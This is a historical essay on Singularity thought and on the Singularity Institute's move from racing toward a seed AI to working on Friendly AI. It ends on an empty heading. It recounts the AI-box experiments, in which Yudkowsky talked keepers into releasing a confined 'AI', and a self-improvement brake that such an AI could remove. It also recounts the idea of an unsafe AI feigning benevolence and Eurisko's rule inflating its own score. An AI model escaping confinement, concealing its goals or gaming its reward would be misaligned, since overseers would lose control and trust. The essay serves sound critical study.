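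The speed of progress depends largely on how far simulation can replace work in the real world. Suppose machines simulate a million times faster than people think. If simulation can do half the work of a research project, and the other half still takes as long as before, the project finishes only twice as fast. At 90 per cent it finishes ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent about a hundred times. Mathematics and software could therefore advance much faster than medicine. Max More, the philosopher who had founded the Extropian movement, argued that society would impose similar limits. He expected a surge rather than a singularity because even a superintelligence would need money and other people's cooperation.

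Vinge called the sudden change a "plausible side effect" of superintelligence and supported it mainly by repeating his comparison with evolution. Hanson rightly complained that this was not an analysis. By the end of the debate, he believed that Vinge's concept meant little more than that big changes would follow once superhuman minds exist, and that the date and speed were separate opinions. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), a working paper from the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, makes the same objection to later philosophical defences of the idea, arguing that they too rest on implausible assumptions about growth.

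Vinge hoped he was wrong about the speed of the takeoff, and told More that a soft one would be "ever so much safer." The worst case he could imagine was a hard takeoff during an arms race. Two countries, both convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would win permanently, would spy on each other with better and better technology until they took enormous risks in the final hours. He thought this might cause extinction. The scenario combined his argument about competition with his fear of a sudden runaway, and he presented it as something to dread, not as a reason to get there first.

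Vinge was also wary of enthusiasm, including his own. The young programmer Eliezer Yudkowsky had called the Singularity both good and practically inevitable. Vinge wanted to say "yes, yes", but noted that many of the most successful ideologies had made both claims, whether or not they were true.

### The Singularity that doesn't happen

In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a 2007 talk to the Long Now Foundation, Vinge said he still considered the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. If it didn't arrive, he thought the most likely reason would be that nobody had worked out how to write the software.

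In 1998 he had stated this idea as a mock law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", without claiming that it was true. The law holds that the effectiveness of software can rise only in proportion to the logarithm of the hardware's power. Suppose a system's effectiveness is 6 on a computer that performs a million (10^6) operations a second. On a computer a million times as powerful, it would be 12. Hardware whose power doubles every eighteen months takes about thirty years to improve that much, so in thirty years the software would become only twice as effective.

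In the 2007 talk, Vinge described such a world. Big software projects fail more and more spectacularly, customers stop wanting faster chips that nobody can use properly, and manufacturers stop improving them. By 2040, elderly nerds in retirement homes ask where the Singularity is. He called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and sketched three futures that might follow. In the first, the great powers return to threatening each other with nuclear destruction. In the second, a golden age, the population falls peacefully and everyone lives well. In the third, the "Wheel of Time", civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. He feared that the third was much more plausible than the second, and urged people to build self-sufficient settlements in space. He thought a future without superintelligence might be dangerous too.

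In 1998 he had also suggested how to tell which outcome was more likely. If people went on building large systems by conventional software engineering, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If the most powerful systems began to rely on unpredictable, "biological" methods, the Singularity was probably on its way. He thought the answer might be apparent in ten or fifteen years. In 2012, within that range, a neural network that had learned from examples won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Today's leading AI systems are much larger networks of the same general kind.

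His dates are harder to judge. The thirty years he gave in 1993 ended in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, which was impressive but not generally superhuman. As of December 2026, AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies, but they still do some ordinary professional work worse than capable people. In 2007 Vinge defined the singularity as the creation of beings who surpass people "in every intellectual and creative dimension", and no system meets that standard yet. He was right that it would not happen before 2005, and his range has four years left. AI systems have also improved over many years in public view, which so far looks more like the soft takeoff he hoped for than the hard one he expected.

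## Eliezer Yudkowsky's plan to reach the Singularity, 1996 to 2000

Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted people to cause the Singularity as soon as they could, whereas Vinge was nervous about it and hoped it would come slowly. Yudkowsky was a self-taught programmer who published his first long essay on the subject in 1996, at 17. By 20, he had written a plan to reach the Singularity by 2010, written a set of principles for the people who would help, and co-founded an institute to do the work.

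### From believers to activists

Yudkowsky found his first audience among the Extropians, who hoped to overcome human limits, including ageing and death. Max More and Tom Bell had started the movement's magazine, *Extropy*, in 1988, and a mailing list followed. Many members wanted markets to replace government altogether. Mark Plus, an Extropian, coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believes that technological progress will cause a singularity in human history, whether or not they work to bring it about.

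In November 1996, Yudkowsky announced two essays to the list in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*. One included what he called the interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Some members disliked the tone, and one warned that the idea could lead to "cultishness, and passivity". Yudkowsky answered the charge of passivity in *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996), where he said he wanted people to create greater-than-human minds quickly and let those minds handle everything else. He made the charge of cultishness harder to dismiss by telling his critics that all their arguments came from a "merely human mind", since his own arguments did too.

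In April 1999 Yudkowsky started a separate mailing list. *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999) explained that people had complained of too little practical discussion among the Extropians, too many poor posts, and nobody with the resources to do anything. He would admit people who could offer "time, brains, influence, or money". Brains were already plentiful, so he would relax the standards for any millionaire who thought he might be interested. The rules kept the list practical by excluding philosophy, ethics and the question of whether a future was desirable in principle. Anyone who wanted to discuss those subjects had to do so back among the Extropians.

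In January 2000, *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) made the change of meaning explicit by redefining a Singularitarian as someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence through technology is desirable "and who works to that end".

### Infinitely many doublings in four years

Yudkowsky's best-known argument for a fast Singularity opens the 1996 essay, "Staring into the Singularity". Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, reprinted the passage on her blog. Computing speed doubles every two years because researchers do two years of work. Suppose AIs equal to those researchers take over, and run on the computers they design. The first doubling takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so they do the next two years of work in one calendar year, the next in six months, and so on:

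2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 4

Infinitely many doublings fit before the four-year mark, so this is a singularity in the mathematical sense, like that of the curve 1/(T − t) at t = T. If the machines improve smoothly instead of in steps, at a constant proportional rate per year of their own thinking, their speed s obeys ds/dt = (ln 2 / 2)s², because s such years pass in each calendar year. The speed then becomes infinite sooner, after 2/ln 2, or about 2.9, calendar years.

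Yudkowsky calculated that computers would match the brain in 2021, and added that he would like to do it sooner. He revised the essay over the years, so the date may not go back to 1996. Papworth compared the forecast with a joke prediction that Elvis impersonators would make up a third of the world's population by 2019. The joke is a fair warning against extrapolating trends, but Yudkowsky also described a mechanism, so his argument depends on whether the assumptions behind it hold.

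Yudkowsky assumed that the AIs could replace the entire research effort from the first day, that every doubling would take the same amount of thought, that nothing except thinking would take time, and that speed had no upper limit. The table shows what happens if manufacturing each new generation takes three months, however fast its designers think.

| Doubling | Speed afterwards | Time, thinking only | Time, with manufacturing |
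|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 times | 2 years | 2 years 3 months |
| Second | 4 times | 1 year | 1 year 3 months |
| Third | 8 times | 6 months | 9 months |
| Tenth | About 1,000 times | 34 hours | 3 months and 34 hours |
| Twentieth | About 1 million times | 2 minutes | 3 months |
| All twenty | | Just under 4 years | 9 years |

Physical limits rule out infinite speed, but they don't weaken the argument much. If nothing could think more than a million times as fast as a person, the doublings would stop only two minutes before the four years were up.

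Diminishing returns are a more serious problem. As with Good's machines, if every doubling takes twice as much thought as the last, the AIs merely keep Moore's law going at a steady pace. Yudkowsky later noted that the cost of building a chip factory also kept doubling, which suggests that hardware progress required more and more resources. Software may be different. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research group Forethought, estimates that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. In its model, AIs that fully automated this research could therefore accelerate progress without any new hardware. But the report treats a fixed supply of computing power as a major obstacle that could still prevent this.

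Yudkowsky later took the pace of the outside world more seriously. In 2008, in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he asked how much faster Intel's engineers would improve chips if they had computers from ten years in the future, and rejected the idea that they would work ten times as fast. The example shows that faster computers alone are not enough, but it doesn't refute his 1996 argument, because the engineers' own brains would be no faster. *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which announced his 2013 paper, still listed as a question how much the need to sense and manipulate the world would slow faster thinkers.

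### More than speed

In Hanson's 1998 discussion, Max More had objected that AI might reach human level and stay there for some time. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, called this the best objection anyone had raised, and his answer no longer relied on speed alone. He distinguished a program's intelligence from its computing power and from its efficiency, meaning how much intelligence it gets out of that power. He argued that a more intelligent program can rewrite itself to be more efficient, which makes it still more intelligent.

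Whether this continues depends on the size of each gain compared with the one before. If the gains keep halving, the process levels off, but if every gain produces another at least as large, the total grows without limit. Yudkowsky used the term "Transcend Point" for the level at which this unlimited growth begins. He guessed that a program would get stuck well below human intelligence because it could not understand its own architecture, and would then quickly surpass people once it could.

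Yudkowsky admitted that More might be right, since all people have roughly similar intelligence, which could be a sign of a barrier that would stop machines at the same level. He replied that genes direct the wiring of human brains, so human intelligence has never redesigned itself, and the level it reached is little evidence of where a self-improving program would stop. This is a good answer to the argument from human brains, but it doesn't show that a program's gains would be large enough to keep the process going. Yudkowsky subtitled the essay "A Series of Educated Guesses".

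### A race against nanotechnology

On New Year's Day 2000, Yudkowsky told the Extropians that his plan was open to the public (*SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, 2000). *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) is an "interventionist timeline", which describes how to change the future instead of predicting it. He set 2010 as the target and preferred 2005, though he conceded that his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt was a little unrealistic.

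Yudkowsky was in a hurry because of nanotechnology, by which he meant the machines Drexler had proposed for building things molecule by molecule. He expected governments and other powerful organisations to develop weapons with it, then use them for blackmail or attack before anyone else caught up. He thought these weapons lacked several features of nuclear weapons that had made nuclear war unlikely. He thought most, perhaps all, of the world's population might die, though he admitted that he found it hard to picture exactly how this would happen.

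To find out what could arrive before nanotechnology, Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would appear if work on it continued at its current rate and none of the others came first. He put nanotechnology at about 2010, AI at 2020 and the uploading of human minds at 2040. Uploading was too far behind, but he thought money and effort could speed up AI, which was only ten years late. This reversed his 1996 plan to enhance human intelligence first, which he had favored because he doubted that ordinary people could design an AI.

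Yudkowsky's argument for haste depends almost entirely on the ten-year gap he predicted between nanotechnology and AI, and his date for nanotechnology was badly wrong. Working from experts' guesses, he gave a 95 per cent chance that it would arrive between 2002 and 2020, then moved his central estimate even earlier. The machines Drexler described had not appeared by 2020, and AI would have arrived first without any effort to speed it up.

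Yudkowsky also made plans in case his main plan failed. He wanted people to design space survival stations in advance, so that somebody could build them before any fighting started. He suggested preparing a crude seed AI to run on nanotechnological computers, whose enormous speed would make up for its stupidity. He also proposed storing knowledge about AI somewhere likely to survive a nuclear war, perhaps in Australia.

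### From Eurisko to a seed AI

A seed AI is a program that starts below human level but can redesign itself to become more intelligent. Yudkowsky considered Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, the best existing example. Eurisko looked for rules of thumb, tested them and kept the ones that worked. It could also change how it searched by applying its rules to one another. Lenat used it to design circuits, as well as fleets that won the national championship of a space-war game in 1981 and 1982.

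Eurisko is weaker evidence for an independent seed AI than it sounds, because Lenat reviewed its ideas and threw out the bad ones. He claimed about 60 per cent of the credit for the first championship. Their partnership was closer to what Vinge called intelligence amplification. Yudkowsky knew that Eurisko could not program itself to handle new subjects, and he thought that was where it had got stuck.

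He thought a mind was too complex for any one project to build with a realistic budget. He therefore wanted volunteers to write the core of the AI as open-source software, which anyone can read, use and improve, and companies to supply the rest because they could make money from it. The plan has fourteen stages, which come down to these steps:

1. Release Flare, a programming language that makes programs easy for other programs to read and annotate.
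2. Release Aicore, an AI framework to which programmers can add a module for each subject, and sell companies on it as a way to make software cheaper.
3. Let copies of Aicore around the world share what they learn.
4. Combine the two into a program that can translate any code into any other, including its own, and so make itself faster.
5. Rewrite Aicore until it understands its own design.
6. Use the result to build Elisson, the seed AI, and run it on the best computer available.

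A module would represent the parts of its subject, notice simple facts about them, understand what purposes they serve, and invent designs to meet a goal. A programmer might write one for a company's cash flow. If Aicore had already learned to look for anomalies elsewhere, it could soon look for them in the cash flow. Yudkowsky cared most about a module for computer code. People have a visual cortex for pictures but nothing similar for programs, so he compared a programmer to a blind person painting one dot at a time.

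Yudkowsky chose his market shrewdly. He wrote that information technology accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States, and he wanted to help programmers, whereas earlier AI companies had promised to replace experts. Programming did become one of AI's main commercial uses in the 2020s, although the systems are neural networks trained on existing code, not collections of hand-written modules.

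The schedule was much less convincing. He hoped for a first version of Flare within a year, an impressive Aicore in two or three, and a substantial number of users after four. That left six years for everything else. Flare was supposed to be the easy part, but he had only half a megabyte of notes and no finished design, and he admitted to "aggravated vaporware".

Yudkowsky's plan gives the least detail about its hardest step, turning the program of step 5 into Elisson. He wrote that the program might know all sorts of coding tricks and still be unable to do science or discuss philosophy, and that to get from there to Elisson, "we will add the spark of creativity". He referred readers to a longer design, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, but expected to have revised it extensively by the time anyone needed it.

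If Elisson showed promise, the institute would quietly rent a supercomputer, perhaps for a few days at a cost of a couple of million dollars. Yudkowsky expected Elisson to pass quickly from well below human intelligence to well above it. It would then develop nanotechnology, probably within days, using a few machines in the institute's basement. Tiny robots would multiply unnoticed until they could disable the world's nuclear weapons and stop riots. He thought the weapons he feared from governments would be safe because a superintelligence would have them first.

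### Money, readers and the law

Yudkowsky wanted a charity to carry out the plan. He ruled out venture capital because investors would want to own the design and make a profit, while he was trying to bring about "the end of the human condition". His best guess was that the work could start with $100,000 if $300,000 was available to keep it going for three years.

| Money available | What the institute could do |
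|---|---|
| $1,000 to $12,000 | Register as a charity and apply for grants |
| $100,000 to $1 million | Pay one programmer to write Flare and Yudkowsky to write Aicore |
| About $10 million | Employ development teams and writers, and open an office |
| $100 million to $1 billion | Build the seed AI at full speed and campaign for it on a large scale |

Yudkowsky expected most of the money to come from foundations and rich people in Silicon Valley, and hoped the Singularity would become "the charity of choice for every technomillionaire".

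The publicity was mainly meant to recruit such people, along with programmers. Yudkowsky estimated that a thousand readers would produce one useful helper, and wanted to start with places such as the technology website Slashdot. He ranked audiences by how strange a future they could accept calmly, and advised writers to go no more than two levels beyond their readers' own. He thought an introductory article should stay vague about what a superintelligence would do, so that readers could imagine as much as they were comfortable with, and should link to the full story for those who wanted more.

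Yudkowsky set limits on this vagueness. Writers had to believe every statement they made, and a reader who went on to the full story should not feel that the article had lied. But a vague article can mislead without saying anything false. A reader who imagines brilliant scientists curing diseases has no chance to object to a machine that takes the solar system apart, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. He preferred to reach the Singularity before it became a public issue at all. He saw an ethical problem in leaving ordinary people out, but thought the problem somewhat moot because they would hear about the Singularity anyway.

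Yudkowsky thought a complete ban on AI research was unlikely in the United States. He said Singularitarians should oppose any attempt by legislators to regulate the work, and evade the rules if that failed. He suggested keeping copies of everything in several countries and being ready to move the project to Australia or even China. As a last resort, volunteers could work anonymously and encrypt what they sent one another. He had already dropped a plan to run the AI on thousands of computers across the Internet, because it would have been too tempting a target for protest and regulation.

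Yudkowsky also argued that bans don't work, since somebody else will always do the forbidden research. His own plan was partly a promise to do that research himself if it was banned. A ban in one country would have been hard to enforce against a few determined programmers with ordinary computers, but governments would have had more control over the supercomputer he expected to need at the end.

### What a Singularitarian had to accept

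Yudkowsky's *The Singularitarian Principles* lists four principles that define a Singularitarian and five that only describe what most Singularitarians believe. By definition, a Singularitarian makes the creation of greater-than-human intelligence a goal and acts on it. Someone who helps when an opportunity turns up meets the requirement to act 25 per cent, someone who looks for opportunities 50 per cent, and someone who plans and creates them 80 per cent. The Singularity must also come about through technology (pressing a button, as Yudkowsky explained it), not through destiny or magic (chanting a spell).

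The last defining principle was that nobody may seek a private Singularity. Anyone who wants to become a god must believe that everyone else can become one too, and anyone who expects the Singularity to exterminate humanity must expect to die with the rest. This rules out some unpleasant motives, but people who are willing to share everyone else's fate still do not have everyone's permission to choose it.

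The descriptive principles included the hope of endless growth for every human being, respect for intelligence above any ideology, and independence, which meant pursuing the goal whether or not anyone else did. Singularitarians also generally refused to suppress other people's technologies. Yudkowsky applied this even to nanotechnology, which he thought would lead to a very short world war. He feared that if the supporters of each technology tried to stop the others, they would all lose, and that a law against nanotechnology would soon expand to cover AI. He also thought a ban would leave the work to terrorists and rogue states.

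Yudkowsky did support limits on the spread of dangerous technologies once they existed, as with nuclear weapons. This makes his position less absolute than it sounds but harder to defend, because governments that can stop most countries from getting a weapon may also be able to slow its development. A delay of a few years would have relieved much of the pressure on his timetable.

His other reason for haste was that 150,000 people die every day. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to stay alive. These deaths are a serious reason not to wait. They add up to about 55 million a year, a little over 0.9 per cent of the six billion people then alive. Even if the Singularity would end death at once, a year's delay that cut the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would be expected to save more of those people than died during it. Anyone who also cares about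 future generations should be willing to wait a year for a much smaller reduction in risk.

### What would it want?

Yudkowsky mostly did not count extinction as a risk of the Singularity itself, because he expected a superintelligence to be good. In December 1996, in *Re: Singularity-worship*, he listed whether such minds would be ethical among the problems that people could leave until after the Singularity. Until then, a short answer was enough, and his was "of course". He was equally confident in 2000, when his plan was to create a greater-than-human mind powerful enough to prevent catastrophe and decide what to do next. With nanotechnology coming, he wrote, people could not risk being "picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get".

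Yudkowsky's confidence came from his view of morality. He pointed out that Neanderthals could not have followed a modern moral argument, and that he would have got everything wrong without what he had learned in the previous five years. He concluded that a much greater mind should understand right and wrong much better than people do. When he revised the principles in April 2001, he recalled having once been sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical" and that being super-ethical would look like kindness and love. He now called the first claim probably true and the second unknown.

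Even if there are moral truths for a superintelligence to discover, it might know them and not care. A person can understand what a rival wants without wanting it too, and a program could likewise understand human ethics without sharing them. Eurisko had already given a small example of the difficulty. Lenat had given the program a way to score its rules, and he found that one useless rule had earned a very high score by putting its own name on discoveries that other rules had made.

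Yudkowsky did consider worse outcomes. In 1998, he gave a moderate probability to a superintelligence concluding that no goal has any value and doing nothing. In the principles, he imagined that every superintelligence would exterminate humanity, and suggested that people might still share the goal, because it is less pointless to die creating something better than to die of old age or in a war. Like Moravec, he was prepared to value the successor above the people it replaced. But his argument assumes that the successor would be better, and a machine could be far more intelligent than people and still spend eternity on something worthless.

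The plan did cover the AI's goals to some extent, since later versions of Aicore were to have a safe goal system with almost all the precautions of a full AI. But Yudkowsky wanted engineers to decide what the goals should be, because he thought politics would make mistakes more likely. His nightmare was that the institute's directors would lose their nerve at the last minute and demand something like Asimov's laws. Asked who should decide how to program the final AI, he answered, "Well, me, of course", and then, more seriously, whoever understood it best. Understanding how a machine works helps someone make it do what people want, but it doesn't give them special knowledge of what people want.

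His theory of how to choose between actions had the same gap. In principle, a planner multiplies the probability of each future by its value and adds up the results. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never done this arithmetic, because rough relative sizes were enough, but he used rules of thumb derived from it. In his example, one action has a 30 per cent chance of leading to a nanotechnological war and a 50 per cent chance of leading to the Singularity, while another has chances of 20 and 45 per cent. If the Singularity is worth 1, the war −1 and anything else 0, the first action scores 0.20 and the second 0.25, so the second is better. But this counts every Singularity as equally good. Suppose that careful work has a 40 per cent chance of reaching the Singularity before a war and a 90 per cent chance of then producing a benevolent machine, while hasty work has chances of 60 and 50 per cent.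 Haste makes the Singularity more likely but lowers the chance of a good one from 36 per cent to 30. Yudkowsky later rejected the view that intelligence brings goodness, and with it much of his case for hurrying.

### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky founded the institute in July 2000 with the couple Brian and Sabine Atkins. The Atkinses supplied the money, so he had found the wealthy supporters he was looking for within seven months. The institute's stated purpose was to bring about the Singularity directly by building a seed AI.

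The Singularity Institute dropped most of Yudkowsky's plan almost at once. In a note he added to the plan, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI industry might be unnecessary, that the institute did not intend to develop its program as open source, and that a private team would now build the seed AI in three stages. He explained that he understood the problem better and that the work might therefore need fewer resources. He kept the old plan in reserve in case the work proved harder than expected.

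He had no working program to support the change. The original plan would have tested his ideas along the way, because programmers would have ignored Flare and Aicore if they were not useful. A private team could work for years without discovering that its theory was wrong. Open source had also been his safeguard against bad management. The engineers could take the code and leave if the directors interfered with the AI, and anyone outside the institute could read the code. Under the new arrangement, outsiders would have to trust a handful of people to choose the goals of a machine that was supposed to take charge of the world.

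## The Singularity Institute turns from speed to safety, 2000 to 2011

Yudkowsky's case for hurrying depended on his belief that a superintelligence would be good. By his own account, he began to doubt this in 2000, the year he co-founded the institute. He described the change in blog posts in September 2008, now collected on the website Read the Sequences. He wrote them from memory, and said that he could hardly bear to read his old work and was unsure of the order of events, or even the years. His account therefore needs checking against what he and the institute published at the time.

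### The argument from the meaning of life

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky reconstructs an argument he had used in 1997. Either life has a meaning or it doesn't. If it doesn't, every outcome is worth the same, so that possibility can't affect any decision. If p is the chance that life has a meaning, and V is the value of building a superintelligence in that case, the expected value of building one is

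p × V + (1 − p) × 0 = pV

Yudkowsky argued that people can therefore act as though life has a meaning, even if they don't know what it is. Philosophers had failed to find it in 2,500 years, so he thought people needed a superintelligence to find it for them. He thought this also answered anyone who feared that the machine would wipe out humanity, because either doing so was right, or nothing was right and building the machine could not be wrong.

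The arithmetic is correct, but the argument leaves out a third possibility. People's lives may matter to them even if no argument would persuade every possible mind to protect those lives. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely: the machine discovers what is right and does it (+1), nothing matters (0), or people's lives matter to them but the machine kills everyone (−1). The expected value is then zero, and any further chance of the third outcome makes building the machine a mistake. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he had assumed, without noticing, that "right" means whatever would compel any mind.

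He had also considered the objection that nobody can derive an "ought" from pure logic, since every "ought" rests on an earlier one. He replied that the same reasoning would prove that nothing exists, since every cause rests on an earlier cause. But people can see that things exist, whereas nobody has observed an "ought" that every mind obeys.

Yudkowsky's writings from the time confirm his confidence, but he later remembered himself as more reckless than he was. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he says he had assumed that any movement towards superintelligence was good "without a hint of danger". In fact, he had already considered some bad outcomes, and his 2000 plan included a safe goal system.

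According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky's doubts began when he realised that some people might not want an AI to kill them even if life was meaningless. One of them was probably Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute. Yudkowsky did not want to betray a man who was helping him out of altruism. He also saw that such people would have reason to support a rival project that respected their wishes. He still thought this was a small flaw in a nearly perfect theory, but to fix it he had to work out how programmers could give an AI a morality, which he had previously left for the AI to discover.

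### *Creating Friendly AI*

The institute released an early version of the results in April 2001 and the full text, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, on 15 June. It was nearly as long as a book. Yudkowsky (2001) asked how to build an AI that would remain benevolent however much it changed itself. He called an AI Friendly if it helps people and doesn't harm them, whether or not it feels friendship.

He wanted designers to prepare for the worst. A cautious forecast of a toll bridge's income assumes half the expected traffic, but a cautious engineer plans for ten times as much, mostly heavy trucks. He argued that designers of a Friendly AI should similarly assume that it will become superintelligent within weeks or hours, that it can hide its thoughts, that nobody can switch it off, and that its programmers have made basic philosophical mistakes.

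The last assumption rules out a fixed list of commandments, because the AI would preserve any mistakes in the list. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that treats what its programmers say as evidence about what is good, and that wants to learn more. If they told it something false, it could find the mistake and correct it, even in its own code. Any AI researcher has to make a program able to learn, so he thought the one problem unique to this work was making an AI want to learn Friendliness.

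Yudkowsky also designed a brake for an AI that improves itself faster than its programmers can follow. The AI counts the improvements it has made since they last checked it. Up to 50,000, it assigns further growth a value of +1,000. Beyond that, the value falls to −100, so the AI stops pursuing growth for its own sake and calls the programmers. After 51,000, the value falls to −10,000, and the AI suspends itself until they arrive. An AI that could rewrite itself could remove the brake, so the brake works only if the AI agrees with the reason for it. Yudkowsky saw that an AI wise enough to understand the reason fully would probably not need the brake, but he thought a less developed one could still accept it as a precaution against its own errors.

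He kept most of his old strategy. He still expected a hard takeoff, and he thought the first superintelligence should probably acquire as much physical power as it could, because he believed power corrupts only evolved creatures such as humans. It might then become a "Sysop", an operating system for all the matter in the solar system, which would make it impossible to harm anyone without their consent. It would offer each of the world's six billion people a choice between staying on Earth and moving into a computer with a six-billionth share of the solar system. He preferred one Sysop to many independent AIs because he expected that one of the many would eventually torture its inhabitants or attack its neighbours, but he left the final decision to the AI.

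Yudkowsky still wanted to hurry. He argued that faster computers make it easier to build an AI but no easier to make one Friendly, so a delay would let less capable people build an AI that wasn't Friendly. He expected Friendliness to take less than a tenth as many hours of programming as the rest of the AI, so a rival who skipped it would gain little advantage. This estimate was important to his case, but he based it only on his own theory.

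He rejected Bill Joy's proposal to give up dangerous technologies, arguing that people flinch from a necessary risk and end up taking a larger one. In his example, they prefer a policy with a 5 per cent chance of avoiding all danger and a 95 per cent chance of a 90 per cent risk to one with a certain risk of 20 per cent. The first policy's overall risk is 85.5 per cent, so they would be wrong to prefer it, but that result depends on the figures he chose. If a ban had an even chance of working and left a 90 per cent risk if it failed, its overall risk would be 45 per cent, slightly safer than his own project if that carried a 50 per cent risk.

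His objection to regulation was better. He argued that no court could verify that an AI was Friendly, just as a law requiring well-organised code would only produce code that looked well organised. This is a strong argument against a law on how to build a safe superintelligence, but a much weaker one against a ban on building superintelligence at all, because an inspector would not have to judge the machine's goals.

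*Creating Friendly AI* treats the danger as more serious than Yudkowsky later remembered. In 2008 he said that in 2001 Friendly AI had been only a contingency plan for the unlikely event that life was meaningless. But the text says that "the future of humanity" is at stake, and notes that Bostrom had ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among eleven possible causes of sudden extinction. The record better supports his recollection that he still wanted to start coding as soon as the institute had enough money. In July 2001, five weeks after publishing the text, the institute formally began work on the programming language Flare.

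### The same intelligence with opposite goals

Yudkowsky wrote in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he finally gave up his old view while working on a science-fiction story. The story involved a physical effect that forces a particular outcome without any mind behind it. He compared this effect with human intelligence and natural selection, and saw that all three narrow the future to a small part of what is possible. He called anything that does this an optimization process. Once he thought of intelligence this way, he no longer expected it to come with wisdom or kindness.

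A simple machine that plans by expected value shows why. Suppose it predicts that one vaccine would save 90 per cent of a town and another only 10 per cent. It chooses the first vaccine if it gives each survivor a value of +1, and the second if somebody changes that value to −1. Both versions have the same medical knowledge and plan equally well, but they rank the outcomes in opposite order. Greater intelligence would improve the machine's probability estimates and let it consider more actions, but would not change the value it gives each survivor.

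Discovering moral truths would change the machine's choices only if it already valued doing what is right. Somebody could design a machine to adopt whatever moral truths it finds, but Yudkowsky had expected intelligence to make that design decision unnecessary.

This is now known as the orthogonality thesis. In 2016 Yudkowsky put it first in a list of premises and asked the economist Bryan Caplan, who was sceptical about the danger, which he denied. Caplan (2016) found the wording full of jargon but agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". The thesis allows kind machines as well as cruel ones, so it doesn't show that AIs will be dangerous. To show that, Yudkowsky also had to argue that a machine with almost any goal can use the energy and materials that people need to live.

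He then concluded that his 1997 AI design would have wiped out humanity for nothing. Roughly, it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run. It would presumably have kept accumulating these tools without ever finding a goal to use them for.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he dates this realisation to late 2002 and says it convinced him he had to stop and admit he was not ready to write code. Until then he had compared himself with rival researchers, but now he thought even the best project in the world could kill everyone, because the problem might be too hard for anyone to solve.

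On his website, Yudkowsky calls everything he produced up to 2002 "completely obsolete", which includes *Creating Friendly AI*. The 2008 posts suggest why. When he wrote it, he was not sure that a superintelligence could pursue a worthless goal, and he treated safety as an addition to a project that was otherwise ready to start. But he kept some of its main ideas, including that an AI must want to remain benevolent and should learn human values instead of obeying a fixed list.

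### Dating the change

Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* and the institute's own publications show that the institute shifted gradually from trying to speed up AI to working on its risks. A common summary instead places the whole change in 2005, probably because the institute moved from the Atlanta area to California that February.

| Date | What the institute did or wrote |
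|---|---|
| 2000 to 2006 | Gave its purpose on tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| June 2001 | Published *Creating Friendly AI* |
| July 2001 | Began work on Flare, which it cancelled in 2003 |
| May 2004 | Published Yudkowsky's proposal for what a Friendly AI should do |
| 2007 | Changed the purpose on its tax forms |
| 2010 | Described its aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe |
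| August 2011 | Made research on Friendly AI its first strategy |

The purpose stated on the institute's tax forms includes both speed and safety. The institute was certainly concerned about safety by the spring of 2001, but we can't tell from the forms whether it wanted a Friendly AI from its first day, because American charities file them after the year they cover. In March and July 2002, Yudkowsky also tested whether people could keep a dangerous AI confined. He played the AI, a volunteer played its keeper, and both times he persuaded the volunteer to let him out. Two volunteers are too few to show how most people would behave, but an institute interested only in speed would have had little reason to run these tests.

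The hope of building a superintelligence also lasted well beyond 2002. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that the institute would succeed if it found the money and the people, solved the technical problems and "set a superintelligence in motion" before anyone else built a careless one. By then he was far less confident about safety. He warned that an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces, and he called finding a design that doesn't automatically wipe out humanity "the hard part". In *What I Think, If Not Why*, written in late 2008, he still hoped for a Friendly AI built by people who deeply understood it.

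By 2010 the institute's emphasis had shifted to safety. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote that the institute did "research, education, and conferences". They explained that an AI need not hate people to kill them, and that an unsafe one might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful enough to stop. They hoped to start research programmes that others would continue, including work on how to avoid an arms race. But their main way to reduce the risk was still to promote the development of Friendly AI. They thought a restrictive treaty would be hard to enforce because of AI's benefits and the competitive advantages it would bring.

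They also had a new argument for why a Friendly AI might stay Friendly. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he doesn't want people to die. An AI that can predict the effects of changing its own code should likewise reject changes that would make it abandon its goals. The same argument applies to a machine with bad goals, so the first version's goals matter even more.

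The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) says the institute's mission is to ensure that "the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society", without specifying who would create it. The plan covers research, recruitment, fundraising and an annual conference that drew about a thousand people, but does not propose building a seed AI. With an extra $500,000, the institute planned to hire only two more full-time researchers. In a letter introducing the plan, the institute's president, Michael Vassar, wrote that it had been a leader in "studying the impact" of advanced AI since 2000, but did not mention that its founders had set out to build it.

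### "Someone else will build it"

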